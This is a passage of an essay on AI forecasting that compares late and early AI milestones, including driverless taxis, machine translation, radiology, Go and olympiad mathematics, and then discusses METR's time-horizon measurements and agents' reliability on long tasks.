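The delay was striking, but it has moved her only from 50% to 53%, because she should have expected it almost as strongly either way. Each independent case of this kind multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so it would take 19 to bring her from 50% to 90%. The troubles of Waymo, Cruise, Argo and Tesla don't count as four independent cases, because the companies were working on the same problem with similar methods.

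The numbers are invented. Someone who thinks driverless cars had only a 45% chance of being late under the narrower theory should move to 67%. But that estimate would be odd, since driving is the standard example of a dangerous physical task.

The way people choose the example weakens the argument further. Driverless cars come up in debates about AGI partly because they were famously late. Someone who searches a dozen AI goals for a late one will probably find one under either theory, so finding one is almost no evidence for either.

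A task done entirely on a computer, where mistakes do little harm, would be much more informative, because the two theories lead to different predictions about it. The table uses an assumed 90% chance that such a task is late if AI goals are late in general, and an assumed 30% chance otherwise.

| What happened | Chance if AI goals are late in general | Chance if only dangerous physical tasks are late | New probability that AI goals are late in general |
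|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars were late | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| A safe task on a computer was late | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| A safe task on a computer was on time | 10% | 70% | 12.5% |

One late result of this kind would change her view about as much as nine more cases like driving, and a result on time would change it even more in the other direction. People would need to have written down the forecasts beforehand, with a clear standard for success, and someone who didn't know the outcomes would have to choose the tasks.

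Evidence from driving could also help if Waymo published how many of its remaining failures come from not recognising a situation and how many from choosing badly after recognising it. Its expansion abroad will test how well its cars' experience transfers. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports plans for Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028, where the signs, road layouts or winters differ from what most of Waymo's cars have encountered. If Waymo takes about as long to launch in Madrid as it did in Dallas, Patel's view that general skills transfer easily will look more plausible.

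### Driving as a success

People who cite driverless cars as a warning seldom mention that the cars are now in commercial use. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 by early 2026, according to UA.News. Over those 22 months, weekly rides doubled every six or seven months on average. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

Anyone who decided in late 2023, after Argo closed and Cruise stopped, that driverless taxis would always be a few years away would have been wrong within months. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that year that sixteen years of heavy investment had had no impact on the job market for taxi drivers. This was fair at the time, and they added in a footnote that commercial success this decade would not surprise them. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports an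 analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles had been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. The timing doesn't prove that Waymo is the cause, but it is no longer safe to assume that driverless taxis have no impact on drivers' work.

On this reading, AGI could disappoint people for years and then arrive quickly, as driverless cars did, leaving little time to prepare. The change could be faster with AGI, because a company can copy software much more cheaply than it can build taxis.

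The success of driverless cars may also be evidence about how much computing AGI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs between 10^20 and 10^21 operations a second. If driving takes even 1% of that, a driverless car would need at least 10^18. Computers sold for these cars manage roughly 10^14 to 10^15, a thousandth of that or less. Either driving uses a tiny part of the brain, or the brain is a poor guide to how much computing a task requires. In the second case, AGI could be much cheaper to run than they think, and running cost is the step they were most pessimistic about. They could reply that the cars needed far more practice than any learner driver and still cope badly with unfamiliar situations, and that the brain's extra computing may be what lets people learn so quickly.

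The optimistic reading also has weaknesses. In November 2026, InsideEVs still put Waymo's total at over 500,000 rides a week, so the doubling every six or seven months has probably ended for now. Waymo would need about nine more doublings to match Uber's present number of trips. That would take five years at the pace of 2024 to early 2026, or eight at the slower pace of the last eleven months of that period. Like the pessimists, the optimists have also selected driving as their example. They chose a goal that was achieved late and left out overdue goals that were never achieved.

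The driverless cars that arrived also met an easier version of the original goal, driving on chosen streets with staff on call. AI could succeed in the same way, doing most of the work in fields that companies have prepared for it while people handle what it can't. That would change many jobs, but forecasters would still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

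## Other goals in AI: which were late and which came early

Machine translation is a better test than driving of whether AI goals generally arrive late, because a translation program doesn't act on the physical world, costs almost nothing to copy, and usually does little harm when it makes a mistake. Machine translation still came decades after its first famous forecast. But AI reached several goals in games and mathematics years before most people expected.

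### Sixty years of machine translation

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences and a computer printed them in English. Hutchins (2004) reports in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that the program had a dictionary of 250 stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents, and six rules for choosing between the equivalents and ordering the words. For example, the stem *ugl-* could mean "angle" or "coal". The program checked a code on the next item in the sentence and printed "angle" if that item was the ending *-a*, or "coal" if it was *-ya*.

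Léon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist who ran the project with IBM, forecast that machines might well translate important kinds of text in several languages within "five, perhaps three, years". Hutchins isn't sure that reporters quoted Dostert exactly. But IBM's Cuthbert Hurd also estimated that a computer designed specially for translating would take three to five years, in a press report that Hutchins (1994) reprinted.

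The demonstration used just over 60 sentences. None contained a negative, a question or a second clause, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. The rules depended only on neighbouring words, and many of the dictionary codes existed to make one particular sentence translate correctly. When Georgetown received substantial funding in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 method for a few months and then abandoned it.

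Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had already made the better forecast when he wrote that fully automatic, accurate translation seemed out of the question in the near future (Bar-Hillel 1953). In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) explained why with a story about a boy who finds his lost toy box. Readers know that "The box was in the pen" refers to a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel called giving a machine a universal encyclopedia of such facts "utterly chimerical". He expected the last fifth of the work to take far more effort than the first four fifths had suggested, and a few percent to remain permanently out of reach.

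ALPAC (1966), the report of a committee of American scientists called the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, found that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. It cited a test in which people who read raw machine translations of Russian physics papers were 21% slower than those who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Correcting the machine output by hand closed only part of the gap. When Georgetown tried this in 1962, it took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more.

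The committee printed some of the 1954 sentences after recent output from four systems, and the old ones were easier to read. Hutchins objects that the comparison was invalid because Dostert's team had built its program around a few chosen sentences. He is right, but the comparison does show how much better the choice of sentences had made the program look.

ALPAC also quoted a more hopeful researcher, Victor Yngve of MIT. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible and economical, but said nobody knew how soon researchers would acquire the knowledge they lacked. His undated forecast has held up better than others from the period.

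ALPAC's 1966 report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years, as Hutchins recounts in *ALPAC* (1996). The loss of funding explains some of the delay, but probably not most of it, because the methods that eventually worked learn from enormous collections of text, using computing power that nobody had in 1966.

Google Translate opened in 2006. Its switch to neural networks in 2016 made the output sound more natural, according to CNN Portugal's *A Inteligência Artificial está a tirar-me o emprego* (2026). Since then, machines have overtaken many human translators in tests at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where annotators judge translations by both. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, report that a human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. In 2025, human translations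 were in the top group for only 6 of 15 pairs, according to Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

Today's language models also generally interpret "pen" correctly in Bar-Hillel's example. They have learned the sizes of toy boxes and playpens from text, along with much of the other encyclopedic knowledge he thought a machine could never have. His prediction held for about half a century before it proved wrong.

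The 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would translate as well as a person who is fluent in both languages but not a trained translator. The median answer was 2024. Taking five years as Dostert's forecast, the slip rate between 1954 and 2016 is

$$s = \frac{2024 - 1959}{2016 - 1954} = \frac{65}{62} \approx 1.05$$

By this measure, translation receded for 62 years, though the figure is rough because the forecasters and standards were different. The goal then arrived about when the researchers expected, after looking no nearer for two generations.

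People still need to check translations where mistakes matter. The organisers of a task on specialist vocabulary at WMT (2025) wrote that translating scientific, financial and legal texts was "far from being solved". Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* describes a study of 119 Wikipedia articles in which editors changed 27% of the AI's text before publication. Between 5 and 6% of the errors altered the meaning. According to Realtid, a medical translator told the BBC that she had seen an AI translate the symbol for "micro" as "milli", which makes a dose a thousand times too high. She finds such errors much harder to spot now that the text sounds natural.

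Bar-Hillel gave the same warning in 1960. A smooth translation that is wrong in one sentence in twenty may be more dangerous than a clumsy one, because nothing alerts the reader to the error. He wanted machines to produce drafts for human editors, and some translators now work this way, though not always happily. CNN Portugal interviewed an Irish translator who lost about 70% of his income when his work for the European Union dried up. He refuses on principle to edit machine translations, because his corrections would train the software that is replacing him.

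### Radiology ten years after Hinton

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though The New Republic also quotes him as saying it might take ten years, which have now passed.

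Radiologists are doing well, although Hinton advised people in 2016 not to enter the profession. Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

But employment figures are a better test of Hinton's advice than of his forecast, and Gans, an economist who was in the audience, distinguishes between them. Software could read scans better than people and still leave radiologists busy if faster reading led doctors to order more scans, or if much of the job didn't involve reading them. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

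Two healthcare providers that use AI in radiology have changed their staffing in opposite directions. At the Mayo Clinic, one radiologist helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). The clinic still increased its radiology staff by 55% in a decade. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) contrasts Mayo with iKang, a Chinese company that runs more than 150 preventive check-up clinics and interprets 7 to 8 million images a year. iKang gave the first reading of each image to AI and reduced its number of radiologists.

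Check-ups probably produce a narrower range of images than a hospital that takes difficult cases from everywhere. If so, iKang began where the work was most uniform, roughly as Waymo did in the suburbs of Phoenix. Hinton's forecast was too early for the profession as a whole, though its timing was roughly right for part of it.

### Household robots

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years, which would have included housework, according to Communications of the ACM. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave a median estimate of about 2022 for a much smaller goal, folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes shop employee. Robots have folded clothes in impressive demonstrations since 2024, but usually more slowly than a person.

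In 2018 Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, would not exist as a laboratory demonstration before 2026 or as an expensive product before 2030.

In October 2025 the robot maker 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, and promised the first deliveries for 2026. When NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, its owner can schedule a session for a 1X employee to operate it remotely. In a car, this would count as remote driving, not automation. The household robots in wide use still clean floors or mow lawns.

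Part of the trouble is a lack of data. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody had recorded how hard to grip a wet plate. Robot companies have to collect such data themselves, often by paying people to operate the robots.

### Go, mathematics and a set of small games

A typical position in the board game Go allows about 250 moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so a program can't look far ahead by trying every sequence of moves. It is also hard to write a formula that judges who is winning. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that it would take ten years. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

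AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, so it had to examine far fewer positions. It learned first from human games and then from games against itself, each of which had a definite winner. Coulom's guess was sensible for the programs of 2014, most of which were written by individuals or small teams. He could not have known how much money and computing power Google would put into the problem.

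Forecasters were even more wrong about competition mathematics. The researchers in the 2016 survey gave a median estimate of about 2050 for when AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard exam for North American undergraduates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts said 8.6%, and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, said 2.3%.

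In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the olympiad's six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. That November, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best student had scored 90.

Paul Christiano had been too optimistic about driverless taxis, but he was too pessimistic about the olympiad, where he gave AI only an 8% chance of winning gold. He also gave it a 4% chance of solving the olympiad's hardest problem by 2025, and he was right to think this unlikely, because both systems failed to solve that problem, the sixth.

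FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems with computer-checkable answers that the research institute Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. When the first set came out in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected that AI would not solve the hardest problems for at least several years. Epoch added a harder set, Tier 4, in July 2025, and the best system at the time solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%. Epoch had corrected the set between these two results and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections can explain only a small part of the rise.

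ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things, and people can solve all the games. The best frontier model scored 0.50% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard software that the foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9% on another version with memory features designed by OpenAI.

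ARC-AGI-3 is the weakest example of a goal reached early, because no well-known forecast had put a date on it. The best guide was the foundation's first test, released in 2019, on which AI took about five years to reach roughly human level. The six months for ARC-AGI-3 is very quick by comparison.

### Chess and the AI effect

In the first famous forecast for computer chess, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, 29 years after the deadline.

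By then AI researchers had been complaining for decades that people changed the standard for AI whenever machines met it. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Douglas Hofstadter made the remark famous in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". John McCarthy, who named the field, is quoted in Communications of the ACM as saying, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."

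The historian Pamela McCorduck described a slightly different problem, which was about who gets the credit. When an AI program was useful, people in another field adopted it and stopped calling it AI, so AI researchers were left with the problems nobody could solve. Tesler was talking about the definition of intelligence, but a field could lose credit for its successes in the way McCorduck described even if everybody kept the same definition.

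Hofstadter himself stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence. In 1979 he speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and want to talk about poetry. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won its first game against Kasparov, he said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. His change of view was justified because he had published his reason for the test in advance and Deep Blue showed that the reason was wrong.

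McCarthy thought researchers had spoiled chess as a test for AI. According to Dr. Dobb's, he and Simon had called chess the fruit fly of AI, meaning a simple case in which to study how intelligence works. McCarthy later complained that researchers had behaved like geneticists who breed fruit flies to win races. Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a reply by Anthony Cozzie, who said that searching through moves is the most efficient way for a computer to play chess. He may well be right, but his point supports McCarthy's complaint. If the best way to win at chess has little to do with how people think, a program's playing strength is a poor measure of its intelligence.

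When IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the philosopher John Searle objected that Watson didn't know it had won. He had argued since 1980 that running a program is never enough for understanding, so he hadn't moved his standard. But no score could satisfy that standard, so it can't be used to decide whether a forecast has come true.

Raising a standard is evasion when the critic can't say what was wrong with the old test, or won't say what result would satisfy him next. The 2016 survey raised the standard for Go without evasion. A few months after AlphaGo's win, it asked when an AI would beat the best Go players after practising on no more games than they had played. AlphaGo lacked this ability to learn from so few games, and anyone could check whether a later system had it. The median answer was about 2034.

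### Five features of late and early goals

In the table below, "quick check" means that a person or an automated test can soon determine reliably whether the output is right. "Free retries" means that developers can let the system fail thousands of times with almost no expense or harm.

| Goal | Compared with the forecast | Cost of an error | Quick check | Free retries | Physical contact | Open-ended situations |
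|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Late | Injury or death | No | Only in simulation | Yes | Yes |
| Translation | Decades late | Usually small, sometimes grave | No, it takes a bilingual reader | Yes | No | Yes |
| Radiology | Late | A missed disease | No, the truth may take months | On old scans | No | Partly |
| Household robots | Late | Breakages and injuries | Often | Few | Yes | Yes |
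| Chess | 29 years late | None | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Go | 8 years early | None | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Olympiad mathematics | Early | None | Mostly | Yes | No | Partly |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Early | None | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Probably early | None | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, as each game is new |

Every early goal lets a system check its attempts quickly and retry as often as needed. Chess is the only late goal that allows both. Translation allows as many retries as needed but has no quick check, while folding laundry is quick to check but allows few retries. Whether a task involves physical contact separates early goals from late ones much less well, since translation and radiology were late without it.

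The two features work together. Suppose that a program solves a certain kind of problem on 5% of its attempts, and that the attempts are independent. In 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

If a program generates a hundred answers and about five are right, it needs a reliable check to pick out a correct one. Developers also use such checks in training, where they let a model attempt a problem many times and adjust it towards the attempts that passed. The model can't look up the answers during a test like FrontierMath, but it has already been trained on a great many other problems that a computer could mark.

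For every goal that came early, errors were harmless and attempts could be checked and retried. Harmless errors therefore distinguish the early goals from the late ones as well as checks and retries do, and nine cases are too few to determine which feature matters most.

Chess and Go are a bigger problem for the comparison. They have identical entries for all five features, yet chess was 29 years late and Go was eight years early. Whether a goal is late depends on who made the forecast as well as on the goal. Simon and Newell were enthusiasts at the very start of their field, while Coulom had spent years watching Go programs lose to professionals.

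The 2016 survey largely avoids this problem because its forecasts all came from researchers from the same group in the same year. They expected laundry folding in about 2022, translation in 2024 and Putnam mathematics in about 2050. Laundry folding was late, translation was roughly on time and the mathematics came about 25 years early. This is the best evidence that the features matter, though it covers only three of a few dozen questions.

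The cases are also hand-picked, and the choice of cases can decide the answer. In the earlier example, the delay of driverless cars moved a person from 50% to 53% in her belief that AI goals are late in general. Using the same invented chances as before for safe tasks on a computer, hearing only about translation and chess would take her to 91%, while hearing only about Go and the olympiad would take her to 2%. All four together would take her to 17%, and one more example could change that a great deal.

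### Benchmarks and jobs

All the early goals in the table are contests or benchmarks, and most of the late ones are jobs. This is a serious objection to the table, because people design benchmarks so that answers are quick to check and mistakes hurt nobody. We therefore can't tell from the table whether checkable work comes early or whether tests come early and real work comes late.

Where a goal has both a test and a job, AI has passed the test without being able to do the job. Carnegie Mellon's car won DARPA's race through closed streets in 2007, but the public could not order a driverless taxi until 2020. In translation, machines outranked people in WMT's tests in 2024, but editors still had to change a quarter of the AI's text in the Wikipedia study. If mathematics is similar, a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath is weak evidence of when AI could replace a mathematician, who also has to decide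 which questions are worth asking.

But chess was a test, and so was laundry folding as the survey worded it, and both still came late.

Machines can also affect employment in a job before they pass the test. The economist Carl Frey estimates that the United States would have gained about 28,000 more translator jobs without machine translation. His data end in 2023, before the WMT campaigns in which machines overtook the human translations. Customers evidently accepted translations that were cheaper and slightly worse. Among 100 Japanese translation companies, combined profits fell by 70.7% between fiscal 2022 and 2025, according to *AI’s Improved Accuracy Squeezes Translation Industry in Japan*. The number of radiologists, by contrast, grew as radiology software improved.

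A better test of the five features would be a real job in which a computer can check much of the output before anyone relies on it, and programming is the closest example.

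## AI agents and the forecast date of general AI

Programming is a real job, but like the goals that AI reached early, it allows quick checks and easy retries. If those features matter, AI agents should become dependable at programming faster than self-driving cars became dependable at driving.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. To measure length, it pays skilled professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives each AI model about six attempts at every task. Models do well on tasks that take people two minutes and badly on those that take two days, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at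 which its curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* notes that the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours.

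According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are those of newcomers to a project, who need longer than people who know the code. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

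The longest horizons are the least certain. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where the model's ability ended. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR also had little measured data on how long the tasks take humans. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

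### A constant chance of failure

Few people would rely on a product that fails half the time. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a way to estimate it. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. This is the formula for Karpathy's ride with minutes in place of miles. If the failure rate is λ per minute, the chance of completing a task of t minutes is

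$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

At the 50% horizon, which we can call T₅₀, this chance is one half. So λ = ln 2/T₅₀, and

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as for a radioactive atom. Setting S(t) equal to a success rate p and solving for t gives the horizon at any level of reliability:

$$T_p = T_{50}\,\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

The horizon at an 80% success rate is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. At 99% it is about 1/69 as long, and each additional nine (99.9%, 99.99%) makes it about ten times shorter.

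Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord took the formula's good fit to METR's data as a hint that long tasks are chains of steps in which one failure ruins the whole, and that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes. People seemed to recover better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which by the formula implies about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%.

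Under the model, if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about 3.6 years after the 50% horizon does. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes another 3.3 doublings, or just under two years. That is close to Karpathy's pace at Tesla, though his numbers were too uncertain for the match to mean much. At the newer pace of 131 days per doubling, each nine takes about 14 months.

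### Checking the model on Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is a hard test for Ord's model. METR first measured its horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The model predicts an 80% horizon of

$$289 \times 0.322 \approx 93 \text{ minutes}$$

which is more than three times too long.

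Ord dropped the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used a more general curve:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\tau)^k}$$

Here τ sets the length of task an agent can manage and k sets the shape of the curve. The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. The table shows what different curves imply for Opus 4.5, given its measured 50% horizon.

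| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (k = 1) | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Falling failure rate, with k set to match 27 minutes (k = 0.48) | 27 minutes | 2 to 3 seconds |
| METR's kind of curve, set to match 27 minutes | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |

So an agent that completes tasks of nearly five hours half the time may be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person a few seconds. It may also do much better, because all the 99% figures are extrapolated far beyond the two measurements. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". He was puzzled that the fitted k for Opus 4.5 was close to that of other models, even though its two horizons suggested a lower value.

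The 27-minute figure may be partly an artifact of the tasks used. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, finds that the time a task takes humans predicts how hard it is for AI fairly well overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

Taken at face value, the wide gap means that Opus 4.5 fails at more short tasks than its success at long ones would suggest. Someone who watched it finish five hours' worth of work would trust it too much with half an hour's worth. This is another case of the demo-to-product gap, and it is wider than Ord's first model predicted.

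### Bad luck or hard tasks

A failure rate that seems to fall during a task could have another cause, which Ord mentioned in a footnote in 2025. If each task has its own constant failure rate, high for some tasks and low for others, the long tasks that agents complete would mostly be ones with low rates, and the average rate over all tasks would appear to fall. GPT-5 always solved a third of tasks and never solved another third, which shows that failure rates differ greatly among tasks of the same length.

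Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve can't distinguish the two explanations, and turns to repeated attempts instead. If a task has a constant failure rate z, the chance that two attempts both succeed is

$$e^{-zt} \times e^{-zt} = e^{-z(2t)}$$

which is the chance of one success on a task twice as long. Requiring two successes in a row should therefore halve the horizon. If agents always solved some tasks and never solved the others, it would not shorten the horizon at all. For the five frontier models in METR's original data, Zhao finds that the horizon shrank by less than half. This is evidence against a failure rate that falls during a task, but it needs assumptions that the data cannot confirm. With METR's newer tasks, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times.

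Running an agent again will often help if its failures are random, but it won't help much if they depend on the task. In that case, a company could find out which tasks the agent can do and give it only those, much as Waymo began with easy streets.

The 80% horizon is also growing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about 15 minutes in early 2025, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists 20 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 25 for GPT-5 that August. With 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November, the series looked nearly flat. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is four doublings in a little over a year, three of them since Opus 4.5. METR changed its set of tasks in between, which makes the jump less certain, but the jump is too large for that change to explain easily.

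### Tasks that a computer can't mark

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's measure gives almost no information about whether AI will replace workers. He cites differences between the tasks and real work that METR itself had listed: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, and few tasks penalize a single mistake. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people.

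"Almost nothing" seems too strong, since companies pay for the kind of programming that METR tests. But the objection about marking is serious, and METR's own findings support it. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of using an automatic test. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also estimated horizons in other fields, including driving, and found similar exponential growth from very different starting points.

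In November 2026 METR published new measurements using longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth on some tasks and weaker results on those that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

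This fits the pattern of the goals that were reached early, all of which could be checked quickly. But the models did badly on METR's judgement tasks, which were also tests, so being a test isn't enough for a goal to be reached early.

### Agents at work in AI companies

Most figures on agents in real work come from companies that sell agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives agents' success rates on the company's own research tasks, grouped by the estimated time a person would need. Both the success rates and the time estimates are self-reported.

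| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | October rate if doubling the length squared the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 21% |

The second group's tasks are about twice as long as the first's, so the table also tests Ord's first model. That model predicts a 21% success rate on the longer tasks in October, but OpenAI reports 35%. As in METR's data, success falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate implies.

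Agents' success depended more on the kind of task than on its length. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A researcher who had only seen agents monitor training would overestimate how well they do other work.

Agents also need human help with many of the tasks they complete, which in driving would count as supervised operation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's figures up to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that high-level planning remained a small part of what agents did.

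Anthropic said in September that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led what.

METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the closest thing to an outside check. METR spent 11 weeks working with the company's internal data and staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but called this figure very uncertain.

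Anthropic's staff put the effect much higher, saying in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR on much of this. The index behind the 1.9 figure measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other tasks.

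Naam is more sceptical. From the companies' own data, he calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible tasks and broken tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

Part of that gap arises because the two sides time different people. METR times newcomers, and Naam notes that an expert might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would leave a three- or fourfold gap. His benchmark figures are also extrapolated from general capability scores, not horizons that METR measured. Even so, a gap of that size would matter a lot to a company deciding which work to hand over to AI agents.

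Some evidence comes from outside the companies. In September 2026 the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and find users, and faster coding doesn't speed up that work much.

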